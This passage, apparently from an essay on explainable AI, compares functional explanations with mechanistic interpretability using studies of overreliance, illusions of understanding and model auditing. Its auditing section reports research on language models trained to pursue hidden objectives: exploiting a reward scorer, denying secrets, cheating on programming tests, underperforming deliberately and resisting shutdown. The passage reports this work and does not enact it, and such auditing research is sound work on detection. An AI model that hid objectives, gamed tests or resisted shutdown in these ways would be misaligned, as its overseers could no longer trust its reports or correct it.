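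Next they learned something further about narps, such as that their speckles are very dense, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely this was to be true of two other speckled plants. One had the same gene, but its speckles served as camouflage. The other had a different gene, but its speckles also attracted butterflies. The average ratings depended on whether a participant had cited the purpose:

| New case | Cited the purpose | Did not cite it |
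|---|---|---|
| Living thing with the same purpose | 5.83 | 4.97 |
| Living thing with the same mechanism | 4.82 | 5.62 |
| Object with the same purpose | 6.37 | 5.35 |
| Object with the same mechanism | 6.37 | 6.26 |

People who thought of the purpose expected things that shared it to be more similar. For living things, they also expected things that shared a mechanism to be less similar, so their average across both comparisons was about 5.3, the same as everyone else's. They generalised on a different basis, but did not generalise more overall.

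In a second experiment, with 484 participants, the researchers gave everyone both facts but varied which one they presented as the reason. Presenting the purpose as the reason raised ratings for cases with the same purpose from 5.69 to 6.07 and made no clear difference to ratings for cases with the same mechanism. Changing the emphasis alone therefore affected participants' expectations, although the effect was small.

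The narp experiments compared different kinds of plant, so they don't support Páez's inference about similar inputs to one model. They point instead to the risk that someone who understands one bank's lending model by its purpose may expect another bank's model to behave similarly because both screen for default. The two models may have learned quite different patterns.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

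In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
3. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation.
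4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding of those items again along the way.

People rated their understanding lower after they tried to write the explanations. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

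Part of the cause may be that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. Someone who flushes a toilet every day may feel that she understands toilets until she has to explain where the water goes. If so, the illusion would support Páez, since a functional explanation of a model could produce the same false confidence. But this can't be the whole cause, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which have no purpose that anyone could confuse with a mechanism. The illusion was only slightly larger for devices, and the difference was not statistically significant.

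Zemla and Corral tested the confusion more directly. They asked 329 students to rate how well they understood 41 devices, including staplers, cars and air fryers. Half saw pictures of the whole device and half saw pictures with the parts exposed. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.37 with whole devices and 4.22 with exposed parts. The whole-device average was higher for every item except a spray bottle, for which the two averages were almost equal.

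Zemla and Corral recognised that students who saw unfamiliar parts might just have realised how little they knew. In a second experiment, with 381 students, they removed the pictures and put an unrelated true-or-false statement beside each device. One group judged statements about purposes, such as "People use alarm clocks in order to wake up on time". Another judged statements about mechanisms, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. A third group saw no statements. Judging statements about mechanisms lowered the average rating to 4.84, compared with 5.10 for purposes and 5.11 for no statements.

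The last two figures are nearly equal, which suggests that people think about function by default when asked how well they understand a device. Zemla and Corral warn against concluding much from the lack of a difference. The statements about mechanisms were also harder, so they may have made students less confident in general.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* gives reason to take that second possibility seriously. In three preregistered studies, people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood others. After struggling to explain how a zipper works, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. The usual account is that explaining something exposes gaps in what a person knows about it, but explaining a zipper exposes no gaps in what they know about snow. A fall in ratings may therefore reflect, at least partly, a general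 loss of confidence.

People are also less confused about function and mechanism when asked to compare them. McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024), in *Strong but wrong*, had 60 adults rate statements about items such as a scuba tank or a fish's swim bladder. Participants thought that how something works is harder to learn than what it is for, and that knowing how it works shows more knowledge. But they considered knowledge of function more widely applicable. So most people wouldn't claim that knowing what something is for tells them everything about it. The illusion seems to depend on people not thinking about the difference.

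Lowering people's confidence that they understand something may not change much else. In 2013, the psychologist Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people rated their understanding of a political policy lower after explaining how it would work, but not after listing reasons for it. They also reported that explaining made people's views more moderate. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three preregistered attempts to replicate the political effects, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. They didn't reproduce the key results. A bank that shows its staff how little they understand a model can't assume they will rely on it less.

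### Testing the illusion with SHAP

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using an AI explanation. Participants played private lenders who saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, each with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven features, such as credit history and number of dependants. Red or blue shading in each cell showed how far that feature raised or lowered the prediction according to SHAP. Participants could also load new requests and invent a borrower to see what the model predicted.

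They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, took an eight-question test and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant understanding which features matter more than others, and 7 meant understanding the effect of each value and how features interact. A researcher supervised 40 participants by video, and 107 others worked alone online.

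| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not tested | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Supervised participants became less confident when they had to write an explanation, much as Rozenblit and Keil would predict. Online participants hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results. They spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 minutes for the supervised group. They were also more confident in their answers, although they averaged 2.66 correct answers, compared with 2.85 for the supervised group and 1.86 expected from guessing.

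These results support part of Páez's claim, because people who had explored SHAP explanations overestimated what they could do with them. But most of the online group's confidence came before they saw any explanation. They rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only the borrowers' details and the predictions, and SHAP raised that rating by 0.42 points.

Chromik and colleagues didn't test a group without SHAP, so we can't tell from the scores whether the explanations taught people anything. Participants might have beaten chance using common sense about loans alone. The study also had no group that received an account of how the trees combine their votes, which might have left people just as overconfident.

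Six participants thought aloud while they worked, and their comments suggest how the errors arose. One thought that credit history alone went with the prediction, until he loaded more requests and found an exception. Another concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed the effect of gender. They understood the shading for one borrower but had trouble judging whether it was typical, which a single chart doesn't show. The difficulty was in moving from local explanations to a global one.

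Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two explanation tools and surveyed 197 more. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed a type of model that people can read directly. According to Chromik and colleagues, even these experts took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems with the data or the model. Hidden workings can't explain all of the misreading, because one of the tools displayed a readable model.

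### Saying that one trusts a model

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the person had only a few copies to make, adding "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as giving a real reason, although it added no information. It worked no better than giving no reason when the person had many copies to make.

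Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended meals. One group received no explanations, one received real ones and one received explanations without useful content. The people given empty explanations reported about as much trust in the app as those given real ones.

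The experiment had only about ten people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between real and empty explanations. A meal recommendation also has low stakes, like the small favour at the photocopier, and people might examine reasons more carefully when a loan or a diagnosis depends on them. Still, the study raises a difficulty for Páez as well as for defenders of explanations, because if a sentence with no content can raise trust, its effect doesn't come from information about inputs and outputs.

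Other irrelevant additions can also make people feel that they understand something better. Zemla and Corral review an experiment in which people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In another experiment, people thought they understood a neuroscience finding better when it came with brain images than when it came with a bar graph of the same information. A heatmap laid over a chest X-ray may have a similar effect, regardless of what it reveals about the model.

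People also claim to understand something better after learning that scientists understand it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to answers from search engines and AI can have the same effect. If a bank announces that its engineers can explain every decision, customers might therefore feel better informed even if the bank hasn't explained any decisions to them.

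### Following wrong advice

Trust reported on a questionnaire does harm only if it affects a decision. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people AI help with judging whether reviews were positive and answering law school admission test questions. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Some participants saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words.

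People and the AI together often did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. They made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, as Páez would expect. The comparison is fairly strict because the group without explanations could already see how confident the AI was.

Whether such a pattern does harm depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with a model's help, and an explanation raises their rate of agreement from 70% to 80% on right and wrong answers alike. Rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. If the model is right on 80 of 100 questions, the number of correct decisions rises:

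$$80(0.7) + 20(0.3) = 62 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 80(0.8) + 20(0.2) = 68$$

Overreliance has risen from 70% to 80%, yet people make six more correct decisions. If the data shift and the model is right on only 40 questions, the same explanation reduces correct decisions from 46 to 44. Indiscriminate agreement improves decisions while the model works well but worsens them when it stops, which is why Páez's concern about changing data matters here.

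The computer scientist Jessica Hullman criticised the usual measure in a 2023 blog post and the discussion below it. Under this measure, someone who follows a model more accurate than herself, like the doctor reading scans, counts as overreliant whenever the model's answer is wrong. Hullman objects that this penalises a sensible decision for its result. A commenter compared following the model to taking an even-money bet that a fair die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4, which is a good bet even when the die lands on 5.

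Her other objection is that the measure combines two mistakes with different remedies. People might misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or they might judge this correctly and then choose badly. An explanation could improve their judgement without changing their choice. Experiments that report only agreement with wrong answers can't separate the two mistakes, which weakens the evidence on both sides of the debate.

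Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to performance. Explanations could still have affected trust, by increasing people's reliance on both correct and incorrect AI answers so that the effects on performance cancelled out, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

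### Answers that come with reasons

A chatbot's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but people can still treat them as evidence that the answer is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it included sources.

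Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when they were given sources or when the explanation was inconsistent, so they were paying some attention to the content. Inconsistencies gave them a reason to doubt an answer and sources gave them a way to check it, but a fluent, consistent explanation of a wrong answer gave them no reason to doubt it and no way to check it.

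*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) measured belief instead of reliance by asking people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then reworded the explanations to express as much uncertainty as the model's probabilities implied. This made people's estimates more accurate and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The revised explanations contained no more information about the model's mechanism than the originals, so the tone was at least part of what had misled people.

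### When explanations help people reject bad advice

Ribeiro and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment in their paper on LIME. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies didn't. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Two of the ten were wrong, one for a husky on snow and one for a wolf without snow.

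| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

A functional explanation reduced trust in an untrustworthy model. The study's design has weaknesses. The same people answered twice, and the second round of questions might itself have suggested that something was wrong. They also had relevant training, and the patches of snow were easy to recognise, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' participants failed to spot cues that they didn't already suspect. Still, the result contradicts the claim that functional explanations always increase trust.

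Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough. They tested this in five studies with a total of 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

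In hard mazes, people who saw the AI's proposed route as well as its answer followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the answer. Checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall takes seconds, far less time than solving a large maze. In easy mazes the route made little difference, because people could solve them anyway. Participants also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money.

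The route helps because anyone can check it against the maze and reject bad advice, even though it doesn't show how the AI found it. Most explanations of loan decisions or diagnoses don't let people check the advice this way. A chart that gives income a score of 0.3 doesn't help a loan officer check whether the applicant will repay.

That difference may explain a result that at first seems to conflict with the maze results. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that feature-based explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard. People with a good idea of the answer can notice when the highlighted features are the wrong ones, but people who don't know the answer can't. Zhang and colleagues also describe the earlier literature as mixed, with many studies finding no effect or an increase in overreliance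 and others an improvement.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Each read case descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They were shown AI predictions, some of which came from models with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

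| AI help | Change in accuracy from a 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

Clinicians did considerably worse when they used the biased models, and adding heatmaps didn't fix this. Those who saw heatmaps did about two points better than those who didn't, though critics of explanations sometimes cite the experiment as evidence that explanations cause overtrust. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps could have helped moderately or done slight harm. The experiment is strong evidence against treating a heatmap as a safeguard, but it doesn't support the claim that heatmaps made clinicians more gullible.

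### What the comparisons can show

Páez blames overtrust on functional explanations leaving out the model's mechanism. Most of these experiments can't test that, because they compare people who receive an explanation with people who don't. When participants follow wrong advice more often after seeing highlighted words, the missing mechanism may be the cause, but they might equally have responded to the extra detail, a confident tone or the impression that somebody had checked the model.

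A better test would give four groups the same model and the same decisions, including some on which the model is wrong:

- The first group would see only the model's answers.
- The second would also see an empty explanation.
- The third would see a functional explanation, such as a SHAP chart.
- The fourth would see a mechanistic explanation of similar length and difficulty.

If Páez is right about the cause, the third group should follow wrong advice more often than the fourth. If explanations of any kind encourage agreement, the last three groups should follow it about equally often. Experiments that let some people see the workings of a readable model are closer to this design than the studies above.

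The evidence about mechanistic explanations is mixed. Students in Zemla and Corral's experiment became less sure of themselves when they saw the parts of a stapler, which suggests that a mechanistic explanation might make people more cautious about a model. But other experiments that Zemla and Corral review found that people prefer explanations of behaviour that include irrelevant facts about the brain, which are also facts about mechanisms. Perhaps seeing the parts reduces people's confidence when they have to judge their own knowledge, and increases it when an expert seems to have done the work for them. Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to follow a machine's advice, so applying either result to AI requires a further assumption.

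The setting matters too. Many participants were crowd workers who spent less than an hour with an unfamiliar system and lost little by being wrong. Researchers also have to include enough wrong answers to measure overreliance. A bank employee might instead work with a model for months and see only one error in several hundred decisions. She could become more complacent than the participants, or learn the model's weaknesses from experience.

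A user might also stop looking at the explanations. A reader of Hullman's post, who had written a thesis on how acute care clinicians use decision software, had yet to meet a clinician who found SHAP values useful under time pressure. In that reader's experience, people stop using most such tools after a month or two. One person's impression is weak evidence, but a half-hour experiment can't show whether people stop using a tool months later.

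## Whether looking inside the model avoids these faults

Functional explanations can be wrong about a model's mechanism, simplify it misleadingly and leave people following bad advice. These faults justify changing methods only if an alternative does better. Critics recommend either examining a trained network's internals to find out how it works, or replacing black boxes with models that people can understand from the start.

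### Taking a network apart or building a readable model

Rabiza describes the first alternative in stages that he takes from the philosophy of biology. *Decomposition* breaks the network's behaviour into simpler tasks. *Localisation* finds the group of units that performs each task. An optional third stage, *recomposition*, rebuilds the behaviour from the parts. Researchers at OpenAI did this with the curve detector described earlier. They worked out its procedure and then built it into a new network from scratch, which is a demanding check on whether they had left anything out.

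Much of the research called "mechanistic" is less thorough. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the word, two of which refer to research communities rather than methods. The narrow technical sense requires an explanation to identify causes among the network's intermediate steps, while the broad one covers any inspection of the internals.

Their example of the narrow sense concerns a language model that continues "ABABA" with "B". Some of its attention heads locate an earlier "A", and others retrieve the letter that followed it. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires an explanation to cover the whole path from input to output. This example would not meet that definition, because it leaves out how the model detects the repeating pattern.

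A readable model needs no such investigation, since anyone can read its rule. If the lender used a decision tree, a refused applicant could follow the branches that led to her refusal. Rudin argues that readable models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, as in lending or bail decisions. Readable models are harder to build for photographs and free text, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself. For example, nobody has written a short list of rules that can translate a contract.

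A readable model can still be unreliable when the data change. A decision tree can depend on landlines just as a neural network can, but anyone who reads the tree can see that it does, whereas an analyst with a black box has to think to test for it.

### What access to the internals adds

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this in advance. A heatmap can show that the label affected the output, but not why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this, someone could predict that other labels would fool CLIP too.

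Testing could also have established that prediction. After seeing the apple, a tester could have labelled a hundred other objects and found the general pattern without looking inside the model. The units explain why the pattern exists, and someone who had never thought of labelling an apple could have got the idea for the test from studying them.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues make a broader case for access. They distinguish several levels:

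| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets, attacks written by hand |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Parameters, internal activity, gradients, further training | Attacks guided by gradients, mechanistic analysis |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the developer's own tests | Tracing faults to the data or to design decisions |

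One of their examples is an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. By querying it, she can find cases of pandering, but she can't show that there are none. With white-box access, she could train a classifier to tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier could do this, the chatbot could hardly be adjusting its answers to that information. But she could show only that the classifiers she tried had failed, and a more powerful one might succeed.

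Much of the benefit that Casper and colleagues attribute to white-box access doesn't depend on understanding the model's mechanism. Gradients show an auditor how to alter an image to make a classifier fail, even if she doesn't know why the change works. Further training on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities that a developer had tried to remove, but it doesn't explain them. The paper therefore makes a stronger case for giving auditors this access than for mechanistic explanation. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody has yet scaled thorough mechanistic analysis to large models.

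*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) emphasises the value of black-box access and calls it the minimum for an informative audit. A black-box audit observes the system's behaviour directly, so its results are faithful to what the system would do in practice. An audit may still need more than this minimum.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about the objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the three teams that had the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams' techniques included analysing the model's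 internal activity, writing prompts designed to expose its behaviour and searching the training data.

The exercise fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't isolate the value of looking inside the network. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the parameters, so either could explain the difference. Four teams are also too few for a reliable comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a later exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

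Human teams can't repeat an exercise after learning the answer, so later researchers used language models as auditors. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. For example, one model gave advice that assumed the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. A smaller language model had to guess the secret.

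The best techniques overall were black-box. In one, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish the sentence. Tools that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. One reason is that a model asked directly about its secret may be able to refuse without using the secret, and then its internal activity may contain no trace of it.

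### A larger comparison of auditing tools

Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 models from the open language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of inventing citations. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers also used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

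The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any were right. They ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Auditor's extra tool | Needs internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
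| Model continues raw text, with a helper writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Auditor starts the model's reply, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. It accounts for much of the black-box tools' lead, because without it the same three techniques succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of audits, no better than chatting. Sheshadri and colleagues also filtered the output of some white-box tools to make it easier to use. The two kinds of tool therefore had different assistance, and a better way of presenting internal evidence might narrow the gap.

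The value of white-box tools also depended on how the researchers trained the models. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

In some cases, internal evidence was useful, but black-box tools could find the same behaviour. By chatting, the auditor found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. That rose to 8 of 16 with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the auditor knew what to ask about. Two of the black-box tools with helpers did better, each succeeding in 15 of 16 audits.

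An auditor who has the right evidence from inside a network must still form the right hypothesis about it. In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor didn't know what to do with them and asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

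Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' internal activity towards the planted secrets, which made white-box tools look unrealistically effective on one of the models.

These audits also test whether someone can discover what a model tends to do. Such a tendency is a relation between inputs and outputs, so a functional explanation describes it well. Auditors using black-box tools could therefore do best in every such audit without learning how the model works.

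### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 points contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about 50 will pass.

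*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar demonstration with a version of BERT, a language model, that had random parameters and so had learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and measured its internal activity. Some of the measurements still correlated with whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations.

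A harder problem arises with a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's internal activity. A probe could partly predict from the random network's activity whether a review was positive, even though the network didn't use that information. Even random calculations on "dreadful" and "wonderful" will usually give different results, and the probe can learn which results go with which word.

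*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing letter blocks that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

The same mistake is possible with the lender's model. Suppose it is a network with a unit that switches on for high incomes. A probe trained to read postcode from that unit would be right every time, because everyone with a high income lives in postcode A. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the network uses postcode. Shapley scores based on conditional averages credited postcode for the same reason, so looking inside the model doesn't in itself prevent people from mistaking a correlation for a cause.

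Saliency maps can fail in a related way. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Some maps changed, but others, including those from a method called guided backpropagation, looked much the same. Those maps therefore did not show what the classifier had learned. Saliency methods use gradients from inside the network, but most researchers wouldn't call their maps mechanistic explanations. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish the study of circuits from such maps.

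Newer methods have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons* cites research in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in language models with random parameters. A finding can therefore be well above chance and still be no stronger than one from an untrained network.

### Two circuits for one behaviour

Researchers can go beyond correlation by switching off a unit, or replacing its activity as He and colleagues did, and seeing whether the output changes. If switching off the income unit in the lender's network changes decisions, the network depends on that unit.

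Interventions have a problem of their own. Suppose another version of the lender's network has two units, P and Q, which both switch on for applicants with a high income and a clean record. The network approves an applicant if at least one of the units is on.

| Experiment | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Switch off P | none |
| Switch off Q | none |
| Switch off both | every approval becomes a refusal |

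When either of two units is enough to produce a model's output, an engineer who switches off one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Testing inputs one at a time has the same fault. If a lender's rule is "high income *or* no past default", changing either feature alone has no effect on an applicant who meets both conditions. The problem also occurs inside large networks, where other parts can compensate for a missing one.

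The opposite experiment keeps only a few parts and tests whether they are enough. P alone reproduces every decision, and so does Q. Two researchers could therefore present circuits that have no units in common, each with perfect fidelity. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) found this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to search exhaustively. *The Dead Salmons* reports that such studies have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, some of them in random networks.

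*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes redundancy inside a network from the problem with functional explanations. Inputs and outputs *underspecify* a mechanism because they are consistent with several possible ones. A redundant network *overdetermines* its output because it actually contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce that output.

Access to the internals has a real advantage, because more targeted interventions can reveal redundancy, as switching off both units does in the example. No number of queries can distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output. But the number of possible interventions grows quickly, since 100 units form 4,950 pairs and more than 160,000 groups of three. Testing every combination of parts in a large network is as infeasible as testing every input.

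Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless hold that each network has one correct explanation, which is the computations it performs on what it has learned to represent. This can be reconciled with Méloux's findings. The one full explanation of the lender's network is that P and Q both detect good applicants and either is enough. Each of the two smaller circuits leaves out half of this. But nobody could read the full explanation of a network with billions of parameters, so researchers have to choose what to omit. Like anyone who uses a surrogate, they then have to judge whether the omission matters for their purpose.

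### People who can see how a model works

If overtrust comes from not seeing how a model works, people should rely on the model more sensibly when they can see how it works. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants could see its weights and others could not, but the predictions were the same.

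Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict. However, seeing the weights didn't lead them to follow the model more closely when that would have helped them, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Because everyone received the same predictions, the difference must have come from showing the weights. This poses a problem for Páez's diagnosis, since the participants who saw the weights knew exactly how the model worked and still missed its errors. The result doesn't show that functional explanations are better, because no group received one. Property market professionals might also have made better use of the weights.

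In 2016, the psychologist Emily Hopkins and colleagues reported that the appeal of irrelevant facts extends beyond those about the brain. In several sciences, people preferred explanations that included logically irrelevant information about smaller parts or more basic processes. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite other studies in which people preferred explanations that described a causal mechanism. A bank could therefore make a weak explanation more convincing by mentioning which units of its network were active, although none of these experiments tested that.

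None of these studies gave people a mechanistic explanation of a trained network and counted how often they then followed wrong advice. The nearest evidence concerns AI auditors. In one control condition, Cywiński and colleagues gave their auditor internal information from a model that had never learned the secret. In most cases, this irrelevant information either made no difference to the auditor's success or reduced it by misleading the auditor.

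Sheshadri and colleagues saw something similar when they altered models' internal activity to make the models more honest. The altered models often produced false confessions, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. These auditors had no independent way to tell good internal evidence from bad, and a hospital manager reading a report about a network's circuits would have much the same problem.

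### Choosing a method for the task

Since 2025, some researchers who specialised in looking inside networks have argued for being less committed to that method. In December of that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that their team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They proposed starting from a concrete problem, trying the simplest method that might solve it, and measuring progress on a task with a clear result. Rajamanoharan and Nanda took this approach when they investigated Gemini's resistance to shutdown and tested their explanation by rewriting prompts.

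*The Dead Salmons* gives this attitude a more formal basis. It treats every explanation, functional or mechanistic, as a simplified model built to answer particular questions. Researchers should state which questions they want answered, what form an answer may take and how they will measure its errors. In the lender's case, they might ask "Would the decision on this applicant change if her postcode did?", which they can answer by submitting an altered application. Answering "Would the decision change if we removed this unit?" requires access to the network.

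*The Dead Salmons* cites Páez both as a sceptic about finding the one true mechanism and as a contributor to this pragmatic approach. This reading is fair, since he now ties understanding to successful use.

Afroogh and colleagues reserve mechanistic analysis for developers and researchers who want to understand the model itself. For everyone else, they prefer that qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it on that basis.

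Mechanists can reply that this amounts to trusting an oracle, a comparison made by Páez and also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi. By contrast, someone who understands the computation behind a prediction can judge whether the reasoning is sound, even in a case unlike any the model has processed before.

That advantage exists only if people can understand what networks have learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. They also accept that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. An accurate account of such a network might be long and untidy, with no general principle to grasp.

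Kästner and Crook put more weight on safety. They accept that mechanistic research takes more time and labour than using an existing explanation method, and that simpler methods are enough for some purposes. But they think it is worth the extra work when a failure could be catastrophic and nobody can test every input. They ask readers to imagine an airport that scans bags for weapons using a system with CLIP's weakness. A written label might make the system miss a gun, and testers who hadn't thought of labels would pass the system as safe.

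A mechanistic analysis would help the airport only if it identified the units that respond to writing and somebody then realised that a smuggler could mislead the model with a label. Researchers have done this kind of analysis for particular parts of particular networks. These partial findings can suggest new tests, but they can't rule out a dangerous weakness in the unexamined parts.
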